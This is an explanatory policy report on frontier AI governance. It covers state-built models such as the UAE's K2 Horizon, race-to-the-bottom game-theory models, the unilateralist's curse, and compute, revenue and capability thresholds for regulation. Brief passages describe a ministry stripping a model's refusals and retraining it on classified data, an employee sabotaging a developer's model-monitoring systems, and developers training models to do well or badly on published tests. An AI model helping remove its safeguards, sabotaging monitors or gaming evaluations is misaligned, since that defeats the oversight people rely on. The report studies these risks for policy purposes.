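The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in developing models itself. On 3 September 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models, part of Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), released a family of six models called K2 Horizon. The largest has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). The institute published the training data and code along with the weights. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports that it also published checkpoints, copies of the model from partway through training.

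WAM, the Emirati state news agency, reported that K2 Horizon delivers "top-tier performance", but it was repeating the university's own claim. The university also says it designed the largest model to compete with leading open-weight models, which describes its aim rather than the model's results. Until outside testers publish comparable scores, K2 Horizon is evidence of a serious public laboratory but not of frontier capability.

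The UAE's other public developer, the Technology Innovation Institute, now has a different aim. The institute is a research arm of an Abu Dhabi government council and became known for its Falcon models. Its latest Falcons include a 7-billion-parameter language model for the Emirati dialect and a 1.6-billion-parameter speech model, according to Al Bayan's report on the new Arabic models. Both are far smaller than frontier models, though they may be very useful to Emiratis.

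The UAE plans to build much more data centre capacity than these models would need. Combs (2026), in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, mentions a planned AI campus of five gigawatts, more than two and a half times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. The UAE is planning the campus with the United States, and American companies are to use much of it. Hosting that much computing gives a government bargaining power but doesn't make it a frontier developer.

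In China, public laboratories appear to be behind private firms. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released a multimodal model, Emu 3.5, in October 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1, a science model built on Alibaba's Qwen3, in July 2025. A public laboratory that starts from a private company's weights can do good research, but it depends on that company for the most expensive step.

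Saudi Arabia's state-owned oil company, Aramco, has a model called Metabrain on Epoch AI's compute list. In May 2025, the country's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain, an AI company that has focused on data centres and Arabic models.

### How far the models are from the best

| Programme | State's main role | Model | Distance from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence contracts | Customer | The suppliers' own models | None at the level of the supplier, though the versions in military use are mostly unknown |
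| DeepSeek, China | Small shareholder | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | Probably six months or more in cyber abilities |
| South Korea's contest | Funder | Upstage's model; Motif 3, since removed | 26 and 16 points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, August 2026 |
| MBZUAI, UAE | Developer | K2 Horizon, September 2026 | Uncertain, because the performance claims are the developer's own |
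| Apertus, Switzerland | Developer and owner of the computers | Apertus 70B, September 2025 | About one seventieth of Grok-3's training compute |
| Aramco, Saudi Arabia | Owner | Metabrain | About one fortieth of Grok-3's training compute |

The DeepSeek entry is an inference from the lag Epoch AI measured for open-weight models in cyber abilities. The best of these models was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, so DeepSeek's were presumably no closer to the frontier.

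In these cases, the more of the building a state does itself, the further its model tends to be from the frontier. That doesn't prove that states build badly, because governments are most likely to fund or run a laboratory where private developers are weak, and the United States has had little need to. The pattern could change if a government spent as much as the leading companies, but none of the budgets above is close to that level.

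### Military and classified work

There is little public evidence about military models. A contract ceiling limits what a ministry may spend, but doesn't show which model the ministry uses, how a contractor has altered it or what it can do. In Korea, for example, Money Today reports that SK Telecom supplied its A.X K1 model for defence use, and the contest's judges counted this in its favour, but the report doesn't explain what the military does with the model.

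A secret programme to train a frontier model from scratch would be hard to hide completely, because it would need hundreds of thousands of chips and the power to run them, and large data centres are visible from satellites. Adapting an existing model is much easier to conceal. A ministry could take a commercial or open-weight model, remove its refusals and train it further on classified data with a small fraction of the original compute. Secret government models are therefore more likely to be military versions of known models than frontier models trained from scratch. This judgement is based on cost, and a state willing to spend heavily on secrecy could prove it wrong.

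### What changes when the builder is a state

Many AI laws exempt national security. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also exempts AI used only for defence or national security. These exemptions are understandable, since an ordinary regulator may lack the clearance to inspect such work and could reveal secrets by reporting on it.

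The exemption depends on a model's purpose, even though the danger of a general-purpose model depends on its abilities. SK Telecom's customers and the Korean military can use the same model, but the law covers the civilian version and not a purely military one, though a thief could steal either. The civilian law might never apply to a developer that worked only for a defence ministry, even if its model were more dangerous than any on the market.

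The state also becomes both promoter and supervisor of AI. The Korean science ministry runs the contest, will manage the investment in the frontier programme and is mainly responsible for enforcing the AI Basic Act. China's industry ministry helped set up the national AI fund, according to *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (Cao, 2025), and was among the bodies that issued the country's 2023 rules on generative AI. The chairman of MBZUAI's board sits on the Abu Dhabi council that sets AI policy, according to MBZUAI's announcement of an earlier model. The United States had the same problem with nuclear power, and in 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and moved its regulatory work to a separate body.

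A supervisor with this conflict can still rule against its own side. One of the teams that the Korean ministry removed in January 2026 included ETRI, a government-funded research institute. But a ministry loses little by removing one of five teams. The frontier programme will concentrate the state's money on one lead developer, and if the ministry found a serious safety failure there, it would have to choose between halting its own flagship project and tolerating the risk.

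Fines also work badly against public bodies. If a ministry fines a laboratory that it funds, the money goes from one public account to another. The EU AI Act lets each member state decide how far its own public authorities can be fined. Legal immunity may protect a foreign state, though US law removes that protection in lawsuits over commercial activity. A state-owned company that sells chatbot subscriptions in America therefore has less protection than a defence ministry.

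Rules that depend on revenue have a related gap. A university that gives its model away may earn nothing from it, and so fall below a revenue threshold such as California's $500 million. Where the maximum fine is a share of turnover, the university may face only the minimum cap. This applies to MBZUAI and the Swiss universities, but not to SK Telecom or Aramco, one of the world's largest companies by revenue.

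### Whether public ownership makes oversight easier

There is also a good argument that frontier AI is easier to control when a government builds it. A government can inspect its own laboratory whenever it likes, but it needs a law to compel an unwilling private developer to show its work. It can also stop its own project without winning a court case, and a public laboratory has no shareholders pressing for an early release.

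Korea's contest supports part of this. To stay in, companies had to submit their models to expert judges, 49 professional users and about 185 members of the public. The contest's guidelines also allow the ministry to reduce or suspend support. Losing government chips would hurt a company far more than a fine under the AI Basic Act, where the maximum is 30 million won, or about $22,000. But the ministry used this leverage mostly to reward usefulness. The Korean benchmark, which covered safety and reliability as well as performance, carried only 15 of the 100 points.

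Eric Xing, who founded the UAE institute behind K2 Horizon, told Reuters that the release was partly meant to show regulators that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive". Outsiders can check the openness of an earlier model, K2 Think V2, which MBZUAI (2026) released with the companies G42 and Cerebras in January. The European Open Source AI Index links to its published data, weights and code. Regulators in any country can examine these materials without asking Abu Dhabi, but they don't have the same access to closed American models.

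But public ownership doesn't cause this openness. Aramco is also state-owned, but Epoch AI has only a low-precision estimate of the training compute for its Metabrain model. DeepSeek has very little state ownership and publishes its weights. K2 Horizon's makers can't recall the model, which is true of any open-weight release.

DeepSeek is the hardest case to judge. If the reports are right, the national AI fund has voting rights that other outside investors lack. It could use them to ask for safety tests or for faster progress, and a foreign regulator would have no way to tell which. Public ownership can make it easier for a government to oversee a model if it wants to, but other countries benefit only if that government publishes what it finds or lets them inspect the model.

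## How the number of developers changes the regulator's task

A regulator has more work supervising thirty developers than three, whether they are companies or states. The number of developers can also affect how careful each one is, because a developer that fears losing to a rival has a reason to cut safety work. Researchers who have studied this pressure using game theory find that extra competitors usually increase the danger, though not always.

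### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

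A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Precautions can change a score by at most 1, so capability usually decides the race if the maximum capability µ is 5, while cutting corners usually decides it if µ is well below 1.

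In a Nash equilibrium, each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others choose. The simplest case has n teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, and all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so its expected payoff rises by εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the added risk to those wins lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five.

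Armstrong and colleagues solve two other cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
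| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams raises the danger in most of the table's cases, but lowers it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 3.8. When everyone's capability is public, the leader skimps on safety if the runner-up is close behind, and a close runner-up is more likely when there are more teams.

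Nobody knows µ or e for real AI development, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes a race that ends once, whereas the lead in frontier AI keeps passing from one developer to another. A developer that expects another chance soon has less reason to take risks to win this one. The model is more useful for showing which factors matter. It suggests that a regulator should care about the enmity between developers as well as their number, since lower enmity does not raise the danger in any of the three cases.

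### Luck, laggards and what rivals know

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. Suppose two equally capable states start with full precautions and one then drops half of them. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 62 per cent if m is 1, but to 95 per cent if m is 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because dropping precautions improves a state's chance of winning more.

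Luck also changes how information affects safety. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams are safest when they know least, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when decisiveness is low, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. States compete less when they discover a wide gap between them and harder when they discover a narrow one. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, which assumes high enmity, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once m exceeds about 6.

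In the missile race of the 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without proving that it had them, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built quickly in response. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A regulator of AI can avoid part of this problem by collecting reports in confidence, since it can learn what each developer can do without telling the others.

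Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser can cause one too, both states take fewer precautions, because each gets a smaller share of the benefit of its own care. This version seems closer to AI development, where a model can do damage during testing even if its developer is well behind the leader.

A developer that knows it is behind may give up or gamble. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that gain knowledge over time and decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the model as combining the catastrophic risk of a nuclear arms race with the first-mover advantage of a patent race.

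The lagging state waits if enmity is moderate or if its technology is too weak to win. If enmity is high and its technology has a decent chance of winning, it deploys early and accepts the risk. The leader may then take more risk too, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. In this situation, the danger falls if the lagging state catches up, because it can then achieve the same performance more safely.

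An experiment supports part of this account. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The participants had far less at stake than a company or a state would, so this is evidence for the direction of the effect rather than its size.

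Stafford and colleagues also extend their model to three racers. One leader with two laggards is the safest arrangement when enmity is fairly low or the laggards' technology performs badly. A three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and that technology performs well. The danger therefore depends on how far apart the developers are, even when their number stays the same. A policy that holds a rival back may increase the danger if it leaves the rival just far enough behind to be desperate, rather than level or without hope. Stafford and colleagues caution that reducing enmity may work better than adjusting the gap. *The IAEA Solution* describes a possible bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

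Their model also shows that safety research can increase the danger. In an example with low enmity, neither state deploys the most powerful version it can build if each attempt has a 25 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If research lowers that chance to 16 per cent, both states deploy it at every stage and the overall danger rises. Further reductions in that chance make the race safer. A regulator that shares safety methods among many developers should therefore check whether those developers respond by deploying more dangerous models.

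### When one release is enough

Even developers that all mean well and aren't trying to beat each other can cause more harm as their number grows. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Publishing a model's weights would be an example. Suppose the step would do more harm than good, and each member judges its value honestly but with some error. The step goes ahead if even one member overestimates its value enough to take it, and a larger group is more likely to include such a member.

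"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives an example in which an action's harm is as large as the typical error in judging it. A single agent wrongly goes ahead with the action about 16 per cent of the time, but with four agents, at least one does so about half the time. The paper also cites the hydrogen bomb, whose mechanism was probably known to only four governments until the late 1970s, all of which had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked it out and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than publication would.

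If each of n AI developers independently has a 5 per cent chance of a harmful release over some period, the chance of at least one harmful release is 1 − 0.95^n.

| Developers | Chance of at least one harmful release | Average number of developers with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 12 | 46% | 0.6 |
| 30 | 79% | 1.5 |

To keep the chance at 23 per cent with thirty developers, a regulator would have to cut each developer's risk from 5 per cent to about 0.85 per cent.

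Real developers are not independent. They use similar training data, tests and published research, and they hire one another's staff, so they are likely to share blind spots. If their mistakes tend to coincide, the chance of at least one harmful release is lower than in the table. Suppose a common safety test has a 10 per cent chance of missing a serious danger, and each developer has a 41 per cent chance of a harmful release if the test fails and a 1 per cent chance if it works. Each developer's overall chance is still 5 per cent, but the chance of at least one harmful release among thirty developers falls from 79 to about 33 per cent. The average number of harmful releases stays at 1.5, because many developers are likely to have one at the same time if the test fails. A regulator might find ten failures harder to handle if they happen at once.

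Correlation can also make at least one harmful release more likely. If a developer is more likely to release a risky model when its rivals hold back, perhaps because it would have the market to itself, harmful releases coincide less often. The chance of at least one could then reach 25 per cent with five developers and 100 per cent with thirty. Shared blind spots probably have a stronger effect, although there is little evidence to measure either. The fixed 5 per cent risk for each developer is also doubtful, because in the race models that risk changes as rivals enter.

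Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone who could act unilaterally should be more reluctant to do so than their own judgement suggests. In one version of their model, a single agent should act whenever it estimates that the benefit is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 times the typical error in the estimates with two agents, and to 1 times that error with four. Requiring a licence to release models would have a similar effect by law, because one body would decide instead of the most optimistic developer.

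The problem is reversed when everyone has to agree, because one mistaken pessimist can then block a good initiative, as when a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it. A pause in AI development that depends on every developer joining would have this weakness.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record does not support their principle. This is a serious objection to applying the principle everywhere, since a society in which nobody acts without general approval might lose many good ideas. The objection is weaker for steps that nobody can undo, such as an open-weight release, where waiting for a second opinion takes some time but a mistake may be permanent.

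### Supervision, relocation and rivals outside the rules

Supervision takes more work as the number of developers grows. Suppose each developer releases four major models a year and a team of evaluators spends 30 days on each model, the longest period of early access under the June 2026 executive order. One team could then test about 12 models a year, enough for three developers. Five developers would need two teams, and thirty would need ten. Some of this work grows more slowly, because evaluators can reuse a good test on every model. But the regulator also has to find the developers, and a small developer that rents its chips is harder to notice than the owner of a large data centre.

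Developers can also move to a country with weaker rules, or stay abroad and serve customers over the internet. A government can respond by applying its rules to anyone who sells in its market. This works best if the market is large, but it does little against a developer that gives its model away.

The largest developers are probably the least able to relocate, because they depend on power supplies, specialised staff and long computing contracts. A company that needs only about 1,500 H100 chips for a training run of 10^25 operations could rent them in another country. Extending a rule to smaller developers therefore covers more of the companies that could most easily avoid it.

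A rule that covers only some developers also gives an advantage to the rest. The model by Armstrong and colleagues can show how this might affect safety. Suppose two teams with maximum enmity know each other's capabilities, and a law makes the leader take full precautions but doesn't apply to the follower. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, the law cuts the chance of disaster from 80 to about 20 per cent, because the follower can win by giving up only slightly more than a fifth of its precautions. If the leader is ahead by 0.7, the law raises the chance of disaster from 30 to about 70 per cent, because the follower has to drop most of its precautions to overtake.

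In both cases the follower wins, which is what governments fear when they consider regulating their own companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines the belief that racing ahead without safety measures makes a country more secure. It traces the idea to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued that a clear imbalance of power prevents war because the stronger side doesn't need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to. But that argument concerns power over an opponent. If an AI disaster would also harm the country that caused it, a country that cut precautions to win the race could end up worse off.

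The size of the advantage depends on how much a rule slows developers down. Epoch AI put the average lead of American models over Chinese ones at seven months, so a 30-day delay before release would use up about a seventh of it. The loss could be smaller, because a developer can keep training its next model during the delay. A rule that stopped training for six months could use up most of the lead.

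### Whether fewer developers would be safer

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would reduce the danger in most situations. But the only public harm they model is a disaster, so they leave out what a single winner might do with its power. A company or ministry that alone controlled the most capable systems could charge what it liked, favour its allies or break into computers that nobody else could defend. Competition limits this somewhat, because customers can leave, employees can take their knowledge elsewhere, and a regulator can compare one developer's safety claims with another's.

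If everyone relies on one developer's model, a hidden flaw or a successful theft also affects them all. If each developer's system has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing in an emergency, the chance of having no working system is 5 per cent with one developer and 0.25 per cent with two. More developers therefore help when one working system is enough to handle the emergency, but they increase the risk when a single harmful release could cause the damage. A second system also offers less protection if it shares the first one's flaws, because both may fail together.

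Rules can also protect the companies that already lead. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a theory cited in remarks by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025). Much of the effect comes from fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A rule that costs $10 million a year to follow takes 10% of the revenue of a company earning $100 million, but about 0.03% for one earning $30 billion.

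The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, applied this suspicion to AI in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development and an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate it. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports him saying that companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that he has also warned against companies using safety concerns to obtain rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint about Silicon Valley's incumbents.

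A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to examine the rule closely, but doesn't show that the rule is bad. Legislators can put most of the burden on incumbents by exempting small developers, and can have public officials write the tests. Ferguson's view of the market also suggests that regulation is not yet the main barrier. In August he called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" and saw the greatest competitive risks in chips, power and construction (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026).

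AI developers may not need an antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Antitrust experts told reporters that existing legal doctrines allow companies to coordinate on preventing catastrophic risk. If they are right, developers could share information about dangers without a general permission to restrain competition, although an agreement to slow down together might still raise legal questions.

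A regulator can reduce the danger without reducing the number of developers. If five developers each have an independent 5 per cent risk of a harmful release, the chance of at least one such release is 23 per cent. Halving each developer's risk to 2.5 per cent would lower that chance to 12 per cent. Removing two or three of the developers would have about the same effect, but would leave customers and governments with fewer alternatives if a remaining developer failed or abused its position.

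## Deciding which developers a rule covers

A government that can't supervise every AI developer needs a test for choosing which ones to supervise, and developers need to be able to apply that test to themselves. Lawmakers and researchers have mostly proposed four kinds of test, or triggers.

| Trigger | Example | Who measures it | When a developer can know the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP in the EU; above 10^26 in California and New York | The developer, from its own plans and records | Roughly, before training starts |
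| Revenue | Above $500 million in the previous year, in California and New York | The developer's accountants | After the year ends |
| Spending on AI research | Above $1 billion a year (a proposal) | The developer's accountants | At the start of the year, if it plans to spend that much |
| Capability | A classified test of cyber abilities, under the June 2026 executive order | The US government | Once there is a model to test |

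### Counting operations

The usual estimate of a model's training compute is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each one, which makes six. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the example given earlier, the calculation is:

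C = 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well under half of the American one. With the same number of parameters, Meta would have crossed the EU's threshold after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens and the American one after about 41 trillion.

The EU's threshold is also less rigid. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (Pistillo and Villalobos, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, 2025). The European Commission can designate a model on other evidence, such as benchmarks, and can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, contrasts this flexibility with California's SB 53, which requires only an annual reassessment.

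The frontier AI laws of California and New York use the same threshold of 10^26 operations as President Biden's 2023 order. New York's RAISE Act counts operations used in later modifications as well as in the original training run, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The tenfold difference between the thresholds greatly changes how many models a rule covers. At the end of 2024, when the Biden order was still in force, Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 known models above 10^25 FLOP and none above 10^26. By the speculative estimate given earlier, even GPT-5 was below the American threshold.

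### How many models will cross the thresholds

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published in April 2025, forecasts how many models will exceed each threshold. They projected the total compute used for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their central case, and assigned 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90 per cent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

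Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run from investment, the price and performance of chips, and how long training lasts. It then uses the historical spread of model sizes to estimate how many other models will come close. It counts only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or set a record.

| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26 FLOP, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI |
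|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | About 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | About 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | |
| 2029 | | | Over 200 |

The first figure in each cell is the median, and the brackets give 90 per cent intervals. Epoch AI shows its uncertainty mainly through alternative scenarios, which range from about 10 to 80 models by the end of 2026 and from about 60 to over 500 by the end of 2029.

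Kumar and Manning also tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their intervals. But they had fitted the method to data that included those years, so the result is weaker support than it seems.

Later evidence, though limited, supports the forecast for 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list, which stops around May 2025, includes 33 models above that threshold, more than the low end of the range forecast for the end of that year. A few later models have also crossed the threshold. Only two models on the list reach 10^26 FLOP, but the list stops too early to test either forecast for that level.

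The forecasts' assumptions are easier to check. Epoch AI's low scenario assumed that investment would level off after disappointing progress, but by late 2026 global spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year. More spending doesn't necessarily mean larger training runs, though, because developers also use computing for experiments and for serving customers. The forecast for 10^25 therefore looks sound, while the forecasts for 10^26 could still turn out too high.

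A regulator's count could differ from all of these. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, but a law might count them separately. Kumar and Manning point out that their totals include models not offered in the EU and leave out modified versions that the AI Act might cover.

They also forecast the effect of a threshold that moves with the frontier. If it covered every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, their median forecast would stay at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90 per cent intervals spanning 6 to 35. By contrast, they expect a median of about 40 new models to cross the fixed threshold of 10^25 in 2027 alone. If each evaluation took 30 days, one team could almost keep up with the moving threshold, but the fixed one would need more than three teams.

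Under the moving threshold, a dangerous model could stop being covered by the rules because someone else trained a bigger one, even though its own abilities hadn't changed. Developers would also find it harder to plan, since a rival's training run could change whether the rules applied to them.

### What training compute misses

Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI cites estimates of this improvement ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At those rates, a result that once took 10^25 FLOP would take between 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP three years later. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, came close to GPT-5 but was trained with an estimated little more than half the compute of the EU's threshold.

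Compute was a better guide when developers improved their models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this suited regulators because larger runs needed scarce chips and energy, which governments could track, and because researchers could roughly predict the abilities that a run of a given size would produce.

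Reasoning models weakened the link between training compute and capability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI trained it through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to work through a problem before responding. The model did better when it had more time to think, but the computing used for this, known as inference compute, doesn't count as training compute. The smaller o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP.

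Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to define. Developers often use one model to generate training data for another, and lawmakers have to decide whether that computing counts. They also have to decide how to treat failed runs and, perhaps one day, models that keep learning while customers use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that two states could set the same threshold but answer these questions differently, so a model could cross it in one state but not the other.

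Developers can also build on existing models. Distillation lets a company benefit from computing that someone else paid for, and a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model starts with nearly all the training already done. Pistillo and Villalobos found that the 2023 order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold, and recommended counting it once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute. They also found gaps in how the order and the AI Act treated models built from others below the threshold. Regulators could close some of these gaps by adding up the computing used to train a model's predecessors, but a company that downloads a model may not know how much its developer used.

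Finally, a regulator may never hear of a training run. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer rents, but a developer with its own data centre can train a model for internal use without any outside company noticing. The expert report that California's governor requested warns against relying on developers to decide whether a law covers them. It cites earlier AI rules in New York that relied on this kind of self-assessment and led to very little visible compliance.

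The same report advises against using training compute alone. It suggests using compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to identify developers for closer examination. This seems right, because developers can estimate compute early. But the filter only works if officials can also examine developers below the threshold, as the EU's power of designation allows. Otherwise, it would still miss a model like Kimi K2.5.

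### Revenue

California and New York use revenue to decide which requirements apply to a developer that has already crossed 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York originally defined the category by compute, but switched to California's revenue test when it amended its law. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic information about their models and report serious incidents, but don't have to publish a safety framework.

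Revenue is easier to check than compute because companies already keep accounts for tax and investors. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large group from avoiding the rule by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. A revenue test also spares start-ups the cost of the heavier duties.

But a company's revenue can be a poor guide to the danger of its models. At the 2024 rental prices used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $70 million to $140 million. A laboratory with enough money from investors could pay for this before it had sold anything. If its sales then grew quickly, the heavier duties would still not apply until the following year. These duties also don't apply to public laboratories that earn nothing. New York exempts accredited universities that do academic research from its whole law, while California has no such exemption.

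California's expert report is sceptical of general measures of company size. They can miss a small company such as DeepSeek and include a large company that is only experimenting with AI. Also requiring 10^26 training operations solves the second problem but makes the first worse, because a developer can then escape the heavier duties by falling below either threshold.

### Regulating the company

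Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that laws cover companies rather than particular models. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This would include a laboratory with rich investors and no customers. They compare this approach to bank regulation, since banks' products change quickly and can become risky because of a failure elsewhere in the company. Drug regulation focuses on individual products, which change much less once they are on the market.

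The best argument for regulating whole companies instead of individual models is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A thief might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that a developer uses to monitor its models. A developer might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. Company-wide rules can cover all of this. They also avoid disputes about when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company can report at regular intervals on everything it is training or using.

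A company could try to escape a rule for the biggest spenders by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few developers. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models well behind the frontier. If many smaller developers could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, the rule would miss most of them.

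They also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, but recent spending casts some doubt on that. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing costs in a single quarter of 2026 were nearly ten times the proposed threshold of $1 billion a year. Much of that pays for serving customers, but the threshold now looks low for a frontier developer. Company-based rules should still remain easier to administer, because many models can cross a compute threshold without adding a developer to the regulator's list.

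A self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes and enforces rules under government supervision, would also focus on companies. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering one for AI and describes a design that would bind all frontier developers. Officials would still have to decide who counts as a frontier developer.

### Testing what a model can do

The June 2026 order is the clearest example of a capability trigger. The White House told federal agencies to create a classified test of advanced cyber abilities within 60 days and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Developers can ask for a decision while a model is under development, but they don't have to.

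*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the government announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was ready, but did not disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date. According to a Politico report cited in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, the tests would apply only to the top products of American developers. A month later, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over the undisclosed framework.

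The government could publish the threshold without publishing the test. Keeping the test secret is reasonable because developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published one, and the details might reveal which attacks the government worries about most. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that US export controls have worked this way for decades, with public limits on encryption and computer performance and classified methods of assessment. She suggests a public measure of compute or ability so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

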